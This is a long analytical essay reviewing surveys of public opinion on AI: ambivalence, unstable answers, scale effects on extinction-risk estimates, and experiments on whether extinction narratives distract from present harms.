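The analysis still produced four groups when any one question was left out. This stability doesn't show that the groups are distinct types of people, because groups based on a continuous trait such as height would be stable too. A more direct test would compare the four groups with a model in which worry varies continuously, like the single factor in the Clearer Thinking survey. Rafe and colleagues' robustness checks did not include this comparison.

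The groups that Bao and colleagues and Fors Connolly and colleagues found could be regions of a graph with hope on one axis and fear on the other, but they can't be sections of a single scale from fear to hope, because they differ in both. Bao's indifferent group rated both risks and benefits as low, the ambiguous group rated both as moderate, and the ambivalent group rated both as high, so the three look like steps along a diagonal. In Sweden, three groups fit best by the BIC and four by another measure. Neither study shows that ambivalent people are a separate kind rather than people who are above average on two continuous dimensions.

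A separate Anthropic study of American opinion also suggests that ambivalence is a matter of degree. It found that Americans broadly wanted AI's benefits and feared the disruption, and that they differed mostly in how strongly they felt. If that is right, the share of people who are ambivalent depends on the cutoff researchers choose. In the British chatbot survey, at least 47% of people were ambivalent if any agreement with both statements counts, but the share could be anywhere from zero to 31% if only strong agreement counts.

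## The view that many answers are formed on the spot

Many people may have no settled belief about AI's long-run effects, and may put together an answer from whatever the question or the week's news reminds them of. Someone who has both hopes and fears about AI might answer differently depending on which came to mind first. If so, a poll about these effects would partly measure what people happened to be thinking about that day.

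Political scientists were debating whether survey answers reflect real opinions long before anyone polled the public on AI. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) begins with evidence that answers are unstable. Interviewers asked the same Americans the same political questions in January and June 1980, and only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times. About 30% would have done so by chance. Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many people have no real opinion on such issues and pick an option almost at random out of politeness. His critics replied that people do have stable opinions but that vague questions measure them badly.

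Zaller and Feldman proposed a third explanation, that most people have plenty of relevant thoughts but these support different answers. In their account, people average the thoughts that come to mind, and recent thoughts are more likely to do so. In May 1987, for instance, a teacher told interviewers that the government must spend more because schools were in crisis. A month later, the same teacher wanted spending cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

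In that study, when interviewers asked people what had gone through their minds as they answered, 36% to 48% showed some conflict in their thoughts, depending on the issue. When interviewers had people talk through the issue before answering, about 75% did. Some people who look decided in a poll may therefore be ambivalent but have answered quickly.

Suppose Daniel has ten thoughts about AI, seven worrying and three hopeful, and answers each pollster with the first one that comes to mind. He will give two pollsters the same verdict only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), even though his beliefs haven't changed. If everyone were like Daniel, every poll would show 70% negative and 30% positive answers, while 42% of people would switch sides between one poll and the next.

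A stable average doesn't show that individuals have stable views. Over nine months, the public members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel barely changed their average forecast of AI's importance in 2040, from 7.18 to 7.25 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade" and 8 a "technology of the century". Individual forecasts could still have moved a lot in both directions. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), which tracks American opinion through the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, can't show whether individuals changed their views either, because its researchers excluded anyone who had taken part before.

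### What a middle option changes

If people build their answers from the question, the response options should affect what they say, and Roser's comparison of five American surveys from 2026 shows that they do. Pew offered a middle option, and so did Gallup (2026), which asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people say that AI's effects on the country over the next ten years would be equally positive and negative. Quinnipiac University (2026) listed no middle option when it asked in March about good and harm in day-to-day life.

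| Survey | Choice | Positive | Middle | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | More excited or more concerned | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Gallup, May | More good or more harm | 9% | 52% | 39% |
| Annenberg, June to July | Positive or negative for the US | 18% | 35% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac, March | More good or more harm in daily life | 34% | Not listed | 55% |

Negative answers outnumbered positive ones under every wording, including the one Ipsos used in the fifth survey. The ratio ranged from nearly six to one in Pew's survey to less than two to one in Quinnipiac's.

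People who choose the middle may lean slightly towards hope when they have to pick a side. The positive share was 25 points higher in Quinnipiac's poll, which had no middle option, than in Gallup's, which had one, and the negative share was 16 points higher. But Quinnipiac also asked about daily life, and people tend to rate AI more positively on that. In a Fox News survey of American voters in November 2025, 50% called AI a good thing in day-to-day life and 37% a good thing for society. To isolate the effect of the middle option, a pollster would have to offer it to a random half of the sample and leave everything else the same.

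Even then, a large effect would be weak evidence that people lack opinions. Someone who has long thought that AI will do about as much harm as good has an opinion, but Quinnipiac's answer options don't include it.

Negative views of AI don't lead in every poll, despite the title of Roser's article. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked 1,000 registered voters in December 2025 whether "artificial intelligence (AI) programs like ChatGPT" were good or bad for America, and 41% said good and 40% bad. In July 2025, the figures had been 48% and 28%. The comparison with Roser's surveys doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because opinion may have become more negative by the time of those surveys and he counted only surveys with random samples of all adults. Still, mentioning ChatGPT probably makes people think of something they use, whereas people asked only about "AI" have to decide for themselves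 what it means.

### What people picture when they answer

Second Raven, a research group that uses AI to interview people, tried to find out what meaning people fill in. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, it surveyed 500 US adults on October 30, 2025, and matched them to the census, which makes a sample resemble the country demographically but doesn't make it random. Borrowing a question from Ipsos, it asked them whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been picturing.

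Most respondents had thought of tools like ChatGPT or Gemini. Others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers, medical tools, or something futuristic they had never used. The bigger difference was in whose lives they considered. About 64% had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of this group, 62% agreed that AI had more benefits and 10% disagreed. The other 36% had considered at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance. Only 31% of them agreed, and 39% disagreed.

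Second Raven goes too far in saying that what people were thinking about entirely determined their answers, since almost a third of those who thought about society still saw more benefits. People also explained their answers only after giving them, so some who disliked AI may have cited job losses to justify their answer. In the 1987 study, people's answers correlated at about 0.70 with the reasons they gave just afterwards, but only at about 0.40 with the thoughts they voiced beforehand. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of that gap to errors in recording the answers, though some of it could be justification after the fact.

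Second Raven's 500 respondents may also have been unusually favorable to AI, or its answer options may have differed from those in the 2025 Ipsos poll it was copying. It calls its overall result familiar, but 50% agreed and 20% disagreed, while in the Ipsos poll 42% saw more benefits and 41% saw more drawbacks.

The study makes a good case that "AI" means different things to different people, but it doesn't show that their views are unsettled. If Ruth always thinks of lost jobs when she hears the word, and her neighbour always thinks of ChatGPT, their beliefs differ but both are stable. A firmer test would be to ask a random half of the sample to think about society before answering. If their answers were much more negative than the other half's, we would know that many people's verdicts depend on what they have just been thinking about.

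### Extinction, with and without a prompt

Most polls on extinction mention AI in the question, which may suggest a worry to people who didn't already have it. The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risks, avoids this by asking people to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. It counts people as aware of the risk if they name AI or something similar, such as robots or computers, but not if they only name "technology".

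The Observatory recruited 300 American adults through Prolific. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. If each survey had 300 participants, the rise from 12% to 15% could easily be due to chance, but the later rise to 24% probably isn't.

Prompted questions give much higher figures. The Sentience Institute, which runs the AIMS survey, reports that 48% of Americans in the 2023 survey were concerned that "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The share was 52% when the question asked about AI possibly ending the human race. That was about four times the share who named AI unprompted in April 2023. In September 2026, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about human survival, about three times the Observatory's latest figure.

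The extra people didn't necessarily invent their concern. Someone asked for three possible causes of human extinction might list nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change, yet also sincerely think that AI could kill everyone. And someone who thinks extinction is almost impossible still has to name three causes, so naming AI is only weak evidence of fearing it. The open question measures salience, or how readily AI comes to mind beside other dangers, better than it measures how likely people think a catastrophe is.

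The Observatory calls the method rough, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. It puts more weight on the trend than on the 24% figure. When it asked for the probability of extinction, many people who didn't see AI as an existential risk still gave a number, sometimes a high one. This is some of the most direct evidence that people will answer a question about extinction without having a belief behind the answer, although number scales cause problems of their own.

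### Forecasts about undefined terms

A question can also use words that most people have never had to define. The Sentience Institute asked its 2023 respondents when artificial general intelligence (AGI), human-level AI and artificial superintelligence would arrive. It left the terms undefined to record how people understood them. The median answers were two years for AGI and five years for each of the other two.

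Researchers often use "AGI" and "human-level AI" for much the same thing, so a three-year gap between the forecasts for them is odd. "General" may sound like a lower bar than "human-level". Expecting superintelligence no later than human-level AI is also odd, unless people think human-level AI will lead to superintelligence almost immediately. The Sentience Institute suggests that such short timelines should make the public more supportive of legislation, but that is hard to infer without knowing what event each person was forecasting.

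Well-informed people's forecasts depend on definitions too. In December 2023, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in August 2032 under one definition, and in 2026 under a weaker one. The dates reasonably differed because the definitions described different events. When an answer changes with the wording, we have to check whether the question's meaning changed as well. Zaller and Feldman cite a clearer case, a Cold War experiment in which the wording stayed the same. Only 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, but 73% were willing if interviewers had first asked whether Russia should admit American reporters. The change must have come from what people had just been thinking about.

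The Sentience Institute found a smaller effect of this kind. In 2023, 71% of people supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% opposed it when the question was worded in terms of opposition. Those shares add up to 108%, so the wording must have moved the results by at least eight points, though opposition was still well short of a majority.

### What happens when researchers ask again

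If people made up their answers from nothing, the answers would be less consistent than they are. Negative answers outnumber positive ones across surveys with very different wordings, and in the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried more about one danger tended to worry more about all the others.

The second point is weaker than it looks, because the participants rated all 16 dangers in one sitting. Zaller and Feldman argue that people are more likely to have a thought again if they have just had it. Someone who began by rating scams might still be thinking of scams when they rated plagiarism and job losses. This would make their answers consistent with each other, even if they might all be different a month later.

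Asking the same people again avoids this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed 1,241 American adults in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. Their two answers about AI's likely impact on the country over ten years correlated at 0.64. If the answers follow a bell curve, about 72% of people were on the same side of the average both times, compared with 50% if they had answered at random.

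That is fairly stable for a single question. Zaller and Feldman's figures for 1980 imply correlations of only about 0.42 for views on relations with Russia and 0.47 for views on government services, excluding people who were unsure. The comparison makes opinion on AI look slightly more stable than it should, because the 1980 interviews were six months apart and the published figures group the answers into only three categories. But opinion on AI in 2026 doesn't look less settled than opinion on ordinary political issues did then. Even people's reports of how often they used AI correlated at only 0.66 between the Annenberg interviews, though some people's use will have changed.

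A correlation of 0.64 suggests that about 64% of the variation in answers reflected lasting opinion, and the other 36% was noise or real change. In the Clearer Thinking survey, a general level of concern accounted for about 50% of the variation, so applying the 64% figure there leaves about 14% for lasting views on particular dangers. This is a rough estimate, since the two surveys asked different questions of different people. It suggests that people may judge some dangers separately, but less than the spread of answers in a single survey implies. The 12-statement scores from Stein and colleagues correlated more strongly over a month (0.80), probably because averages are steadier than single answers.

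The 0.64 covers only 1,089 of the people interviewed twice, so it probably leaves out those who were unsure. In the first round, 9% of respondents gave no opinion about AI's overall impact, including the few who declined to answer. The share was 23% among people who hadn't used AI in the past month and 5% among heavy users. It also varied by subject, from 10% for medical research to 26% for household utility costs and 30% for competition with China. The true share of people without an opinion is probably higher, because some would rather guess than admit they don't know. Answers formed on the spot may therefore be common among non-users and on unfamiliar subjects, and much rarer among regular users asked about medical research.

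Researchers need to interview people at least three times to tell random fluctuation from people changing their minds. If answers fluctuate around a fixed opinion, the first and third should agree about as well as the first and second, but if opinions drift, agreement should fall as the gap gets longer. Zaller and Feldman report that in studies with three to five interviews, nearly all the instability in political answers looked random. Answers about AI could be different because events move so fast. Opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61% between the two Annenberg surveys, which is far too much to be chance.

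Researchers would also need to ask what people had in mind each time. Ruth might talk about her job in every interview and still waver between "somewhat negative" and "very negative", in which case only her use of the scale varies. Or she might talk about her job in March and a relative's new cancer drug in June, and change her answer to match, like the teacher. Even if she couldn't explain an answer, she might still have a belief. Zaller later acknowledged that his theory had overlooked some attitudes that are hard to shape and that people may not be able to put into words for a pollster.

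The Annenberg interviews can't show whether beliefs about extinction are equally stable, because the repeated question was about AI's overall impact over ten years. There is some reason to expect them to be less stable, since about three quarters of the Observatory's latest participants didn't think of AI when asked how humanity might end.

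## Whether answers about extreme outcomes form two peaks

If people hold either a hopeful picture of AI or a frightening one, their answers about its most extreme outcomes should form two clusters. People who expect a takeover like those in films would give extinction a high probability, people who see AI as a tool would put it near zero, and few would answer in between. Pollsters can test this by asking how likely extinction is, or how good or bad AI's overall effect will be.

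### The chance of extinction as a percentage

The newest percentages from the public are for a smaller disaster, an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June 2026, public members of the institute's panel gave this a 35% chance. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. The 35% figure doesn't show how the public's answers were distributed. Most people may have answered close to 35%, or one group may have answered near 5% and another near 65%.

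In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from about the same time, in which 27% called it likely that AI would make humanity extinct. This result is more directly about extinction, but it only separates voters who called extinction likely from the rest, so the 27% could be one of two distinct camps or the upper end of a single spread of opinion.

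The think tank Rethink Priorities (2023) recruited 2,407 American adults through Prolific and asked them on June 2 and 3, 2023, for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It then used a statistical model to estimate how all American adults would have answered. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. A separate model estimated that 13% would answer exactly zero.

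These figures describe a skewed distribution, with one peak near zero and a long tail of higher answers. Ten invented answers can reproduce them: 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 25, 50, 60 and 90%. The most common answer is 1%, the median is 15% (halfway between 10 and 20), and the mean is 26%. If the 90% answer were 30% instead, the mean would fall to 20% and the median wouldn't change.

The mean is therefore a poor summary of what a typical person believes. Half of Americans put the chance of extinction at 15% or less, but a headline giving the mean of 26% would suggest that most are seriously alarmed. Rethink Priorities recommends showing the whole distribution instead.

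### The same risk in words

Two months earlier, Rethink Priorities had asked a similar question with answer options in words and got much less alarming answers. In *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, Elsey and Moss (2023) report that 2,444 American adults rated how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 years and within 50 years. "Not at all likely" was the most popular answer for both periods. They estimate that 9% of the population thought extinction at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. In its June report, Rethink Priorities wrote that 66% had chosen "not at all likely", but didn't specify the period.

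The two results are hard to reconcile if people expressed the same belief in words in April and in numbers in June. Half the population gave a chance above 15% in June, so any group as large as 66% would have to include some people who answered above 15%. Few people would describe a 20% chance of human extinction as "not at all likely".

Part of the gap could come from the dates. If the 66% refers to the next 10 years, the same person could see almost no risk in that period and a substantial risk by 2100. The June participants also gave their views on a public statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If they read it before giving a percentage, it may have raised their answers. Rethink Priorities also warns that people may not fully grasp what their percentages imply.

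In a spring 2023 YouGov poll that set no time limit, 17% of respondents called extinction from AI "very likely" and 27% "somewhat likely", according to Elsey and Moss. The combined 44% is twice the share who told Rethink Priorities that extinction was at least moderately likely within 50 years. The shares of worried and unworried people therefore depend heavily on the deadline and the wording of the answer options.

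### Verdicts on AI's overall effect

Questions about AI's overall effect cover both good and bad outcomes, so the answers can show whether people divide into a hopeful group and a fearful one. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026 what impact AI would have on the country over the next 10 years. The table gives the percentage who chose each answer, overall and for several groups.

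| | Very positive | Somewhat positive | Equal | Somewhat negative | Very negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 8 | 10 | 35 | 18 | 21 | 8 |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 4 | 6 | 34 | 17 | 30 | 9 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 10 | 12 | 30 | 15 | 27 | 6 |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 6 | 8 | 39 | 26 | 15 | 7 |
| Aged 65 and over | 8 | 13 | 37 | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Had not used AI in the past month | 2 | 6 | 22 | 20 | 34 | 15 |
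| Heavy users | 16 | 13 | 37 | 16 | 13 | 5 |

Among all adults, the main peak is in the middle. Slightly more people chose "very negative" than "somewhat negative", but the three-point difference could easily be chance. The gap is much wider among people under 50. Answers from those aged 30 to 49 do have two peaks, since they were nearly twice as likely to choose "very negative" as "somewhat negative", which is probably more than chance.

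One of the two peaks among younger adults consists of people who expect AI to do great harm, and the other of people who expect it to do about as much good as harm. Very few people in either age group expect it to be very good for the country, so the two peaks do not support the view that people hold opposed pictures of AI.

Annenberg's questions about 13 specific areas, some of them asked earlier in 2026, show the same imbalance, with answers gathering at the negative extreme but not at the positive one. In 10 of the 13, including education, the environment and children's safety online, more people chose "very negative" than "somewhat negative". "Very positive" was not more popular than "somewhat positive" in any area. Even for medical research, where 57% expected a good effect, the two positive answers were almost equally popular.

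An older survey asked about more advanced AI and explicitly mentioned extinction. In *High-level machine intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults in 2018 to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. They then asked what the overall long-run impact on humanity would be. *Appendix B* of their study gives the full results.

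| Expected impact on humanity | Share |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | 5.4% |
| On balance good | 21.3% |
| More or less neutral | 21.0% |
| On balance bad | 22.4% |
| Extremely bad, possibly human extinction | 11.7% |
| Don't know | 18.3% |

The three middle answers were about equally popular, and both extremes were much less so. The responses form a broad, flat hump that leans slightly towards harm. The survey is eight years old, and opinion has become much more negative since then. Mentioning extinction may have put off some people who expected AI to be extremely bad in other ways, so we can't read the 11.7% as the share who expected extinction.

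These answers don't show whether individuals expect extreme outcomes, because each person could choose only one answer. Someone who saw a large chance of each extreme could reasonably have answered "more or less neutral".

Zhang and Dafoe compare their results with an earlier survey in which AI researchers gave a probability for each outcome. On average, the researchers put 27% on "extremely good" and 9% on "extremely bad", or 36% on the two extremes together. Among the public, 17% chose an extreme answer. These figures don't show that the public had more moderate expectations, because the 36% is an average probability and the 17% is a share of people. A direct comparison would require asking the public the researchers' question.

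### How a scale can create two peaks

Pollsters can create an apparent dip in the middle of a distribution by combining answer options. When Elsey and Moss asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 48% expected more good, 31% more harm and 19% an even balance. The totals for good and harm each combine different degrees, such as "more good" and "much more good". If each combines two options, the average is about 24% per option for good and 16% for harm, and the 19% in the middle falls between them.

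Percentages also make two peaks harder to interpret. *Various AI doom pathways (and how likely they are)*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, cites an online poll about extinction in which the lowest and highest ranges were the most popular. The post argues that small disagreements about probabilities would give a single bell curve, so the two peaks suggest that people use fundamentally different methods to estimate the risk. A reader replied that the poll didn't show this, because answers that form a single bell curve on another scale can form two peaks when converted to percentages.

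The scale is log-odds, the natural logarithm of an event's odds. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an event with probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1−p)). A chance of 50% has log-odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 1% has −4.6. The scale has no ends, so the log-odds keep falling as a chance shrinks from one in a thousand to one in a million.

Log-odds are a natural scale for disagreements about probability because evidence multiplies the odds, and multiplying odds means adding log-odds. If people differ on many small points that each make extinction a little more or less likely, those differences add up in log-odds, so we would expect their answers to form a bell curve on that scale. On the percentage scale, the same differences look smaller near 0 and 100. For example, the step from 0.1% to 1% is as large in log-odds as the step from 9% to 50%.

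Suppose people's log-odds follow a single bell curve with a mean of −2.5 (a chance of about 8%) and a standard deviation of 5. A pollster who sorts the answers into five ranges would get the following result.

| Chance of extinction | Range in log-odds | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | Everything below −4.6 | 34% |
| 1 to 10% | −4.6 to −2.2 | 19% |
| 10 to 50% | −2.2 to 0 | 17% |
| 50 to 90% | 0 to 2.2 | 13% |
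| Above 90% | Everything above 2.2 | 17% |

The first row comes from converting 1% to log-odds (−4.6), subtracting the mean (−2.5) and dividing by the standard deviation (5), which gives about −0.42. About 34% of a bell curve lies below that point. The other rows work the same way.

A bar chart of these shares is tall on the left, lower in the middle and raised on the right, even though the underlying curve has a single peak. The outer bars are higher than the middle ones because their ranges have no outer limit. "Below 1%" includes one in a thousand, one in a million and everything smaller, while "1 to 10%" covers only a short piece of the curve, though that piece includes the peak.

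People can disagree widely even when their answers form a single peak. In this population, about two thirds of members lie within one standard deviation of the mean, a range that runs from 1 in 1,800 to 92%.

A narrower bell curve on the log-odds scale can reproduce most of what Rethink Priorities found in June 2023. If the curve is centred at 15% with a standard deviation of 2.1, the mean chance is 26%, and the answers have one peak on the percentage scale, just above zero. Only about 3% of people would answer above 90%. So we don't need two groups to explain the median and the mean. The curve can't account for the 13% who said zero, because a chance of exactly zero can't be placed on the log-odds scale. Some of them may reject the idea of extinction outright, and some may have rounded down from a very small number. If many reject it outright, they could be a real group with a different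 view, though their answers would still be next to the main peak.

The log-odds argument shows that raised ends are weak evidence of two camps, but it doesn't show that there is only one. It is also unclear whether people who have rarely thought about extinction weigh evidence in a way that would produce a bell curve in log-odds. Some who answer 100% may mean "I'm very worried" rather than any particular probability.

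Real answers to another of Zhang and Dafoe's questions show how much depends on the scale. They asked how likely it was that AI would cause widespread harm to people, the economy and the environment within 10 years. The answer ranges had different widths, so the last column of the table shows each share, given in *Appendix B*, divided by the width of its range in percentage points.

| Chance of widespread harm | Share of 573 adults | Share per percentage point |
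|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 11.3% | 2.3 |
| 5 to 20% | 16.4% | 1.1 |
| 20 to 40% | 16.0% | 0.8 |
| 40 to 60% | 19.4% | 1.0 |
| 60 to 80% | 11.6% | 0.6 |
| 80 to 95% | 8.3% | 0.6 |
| Above 95% | 7.7% | 1.5 |
| I don't know | 9.4% | |

The highest point is in the middle when the chart shows the share of answers, but when it shows the share per percentage point, the highest points are at the two ends, with a small bump between them. Accurate charts of the same 573 people's answers could therefore illustrate an article about a moderate public or one about a polarised public.

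A response scale can also hide a division. Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a survey of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, that the institute ran alongside a forecasting tournament in 2022. When the survey asked for a percentage, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. A follow-up gave examples of chances as small as 1 in 10 million and asked people to complete "1 in X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The examples of tiny chances may have pulled the answers down, and the percentage format may have pushed them up, since people seldom think of writing 0.001%. If half of a population put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and the other half at 1 in 30 million, a poll that asked for whole percentages would record almost all of them as zero.

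The verbal scale in the Annenberg survey has open ends too. "Somewhat negative" covers limited harm, but "very negative" covers everything from high unemployment to extinction. The cluster of very negative answers among younger adults could therefore be the lower end of one wide spread of opinion. That explanation is less convincing because older adults answered on the same scale and showed no such cluster. Younger adults therefore either are more negative overall or include a separate group that expects disaster.

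### When "fifty-fifty" means "I don't know"

A peak can also consist of people who have no estimate. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999), studied why so many people answer 50 when they can write in any probability. They concluded that many are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which in everyday speech can mean "it could go either way" or "I have no idea". Fewer people answered 50 when the researchers showed them a scale from 0 to 100%.

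Answers can form two peaks even when people don't hold two opposing views of AI. Suppose 80 people in a group of 100 think that extinction is unlikely and give answers spread between 0 and 20%. The other 20 have never considered it and say 50%. A chart of their answers has two clear peaks, and a journalist could mistake the second for a fifth of the group believing that extinction has a 50% chance. If the question had offered "I don't know", that peak might have disappeared.

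A similar effect may explain the middle bump in the answers about harm from AI. The 40 to 60% range, labeled "equally likely as unlikely", drew 19.4% of answers, compared with an average of about 14% for the ranges on either side (16.0% and 11.6%). The survey asked the same question about 14 other global risks, so we can check whether the bump is larger for risks that people find harder to judge.

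Based on the figures in *Appendix B*, the share of answers in the middle range was about 10 points above the average for the neighbouring ranges for both synthetic biology and failures of regional or global governance. These were the largest gaps among the 15 risks, and the same two risks drew the most "I don't know" answers. For cyberattacks, which are easier to picture, the gap was less than one point. This pattern fits the idea that some people choose the middle when they are unsure, even when they could answer "I don't know". It doesn't prove this, because some people may have sincerely believed that the chances were about even.

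The same doubt applies to any answers of 50% from small groups with a special interest in the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the estimates one such group gave before and after a talk at Harvard. Pollsters could resolve the doubt by asking anyone who answers 50% whether they think extinction is as likely as not or just don't know.

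### What would show two real peaks

Two peaks are good evidence of two camps only if they also appear when people answer on a different scale. Researchers could ask the same people for a percentage, odds ("1 in X") and a verbal rating, in random order and some time apart. The numbers needn't match, but people in the high group on one scale should be in the high group on the others, with few people between the groups on every scale. The dip between the peaks should also be deeper than chance would produce.

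The peaks would also have to appear when the question is worded differently. Two people may give different numbers because they have different events in mind. One might count a government or terrorist group using AI to build a weapon as "extinction caused by AI", while another counts only a machine that acts on its own. Experts' estimates also depend on what they assume. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for the chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 was slow and 10% if it was rapid. If half of the public imagined slow progress and half imagined rapid progress, their answers could form two peaks that would merge once the question specified the speed.

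Finally, people should return to the same peak when researchers interview them again. The two rounds of the Annenberg survey, in spring and summer 2026, partly test this. Among heavy users, "very positive" was three points ahead of "somewhat positive" in the summer but a point behind it in the spring, so that small peak was probably chance. The cluster of very negative answers among younger adults appeared in both rounds. In the spring, 31% of people aged 18 to 29 chose "very negative" and 22% "somewhat negative". For those aged 30 to 49, the figures were 26% and 21%.

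But the cluster could stay the same size while its members changed. Annenberg's tables give the totals for each round but not how many people switched answers. If younger adults who expect disaster are a separate group, most of those who chose "very negative" in the spring should have chosen it again in the summer, and few should have moved to "somewhat negative". If many people moved between the two answers, the dip between them would be a poor place to divide respondents into groups.

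## Whether fear of extinction displaces concern about present harms

Since 2023, prominent AI researchers and executives have warned publicly that AI could cause human extinction. Critics object that these warnings distract people from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes this objection, cites a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

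The objection that fear of extinction displaces concern about present harms combines a claim about individuals with a claim about institutions, and either could be true without the other. The first is that people will worry less about losing their jobs after they read about extinction. The second is that newspapers, legislatures and funders will give less time and money to problems like biased hiring software.

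People who worry more about superintelligence also tend to worry more about AI's other dangers, but researchers need an experiment to tell whether reading about extinction changes a person's other worries.

### A fixed pool of worry

Psychologists call one version of the claim about individuals the "finite pool of worry." *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) defines it as the hypothesis that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so worrying more about one threat means worrying less about others. The rival idea, affect generalization, is that worry about one threat spreads to others (*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* discusses both). Worry about one threat may also have no effect on worry about others.

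Even if people had a fixed amount of worry, greater fear of extinction wouldn't necessarily lower their concern about other AI harms. Suppose Ruth has 20 points of worry, with eight for her job, four for extinction and eight for her mother's health. If an article raises her fear of extinction to seven, the three extra points could all come from her worry about her mother's health.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the hypothesis on climate change. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was did not change significantly. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale. Yet the share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" fell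 from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months from March 2020.

Sisco and colleagues similarly found that as people in the United States, Italy and China worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry less about it. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* reports support for the finite-pool hypothesis, but its evidence is Twitter discussion, which is closer to a measure of attention than of worry.

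The hypothesis had more support in earlier research, which found that concern about climate change fell during the 2008 recession. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may since have become a permanent worry for many people. They also acknowledge that the protests and wildfires between their two surveys could have offset some of the pandemic's effect. If familiarity does make a worry harder to displace, long-standing fears about jobs should persist more than newer ones, such as fear of AI-generated misinformation.

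### Five headlines about extinction

The most direct evidence on AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three experiments through Prolific with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

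In each experiment, one group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

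| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
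| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

P is the probability of a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually treat a P below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so if all of them were false, about three would still be expected to pass that test by chance. The adjusted figures correct for this.

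The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also displaced concern about present harms, we would expect the seven changes in the lower part of the table to be negative, but six are positive. Most of these are too small to distinguish from chance, which does not show that there was no effect. But we can calculate from the published P-values that, in the third experiment, a fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of the three ten-point ratings of immediate harm is unlikely.

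The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after adjustment. Reading about extinction may have been a kind of distraction in that experiment, making present harms seem more likely but less serious, perhaps because biased software seems minor next to the end of humanity. The third experiment was larger and found no such fall, though the two results differ by more than chance would usually produce. The second experiment included Britons and had each person rate only one statement about immediate harms, while the third had Americans rate all of them, and either difference might matter. The simple average of the two results is a fall of about 0.15 points, which could easily be chance.

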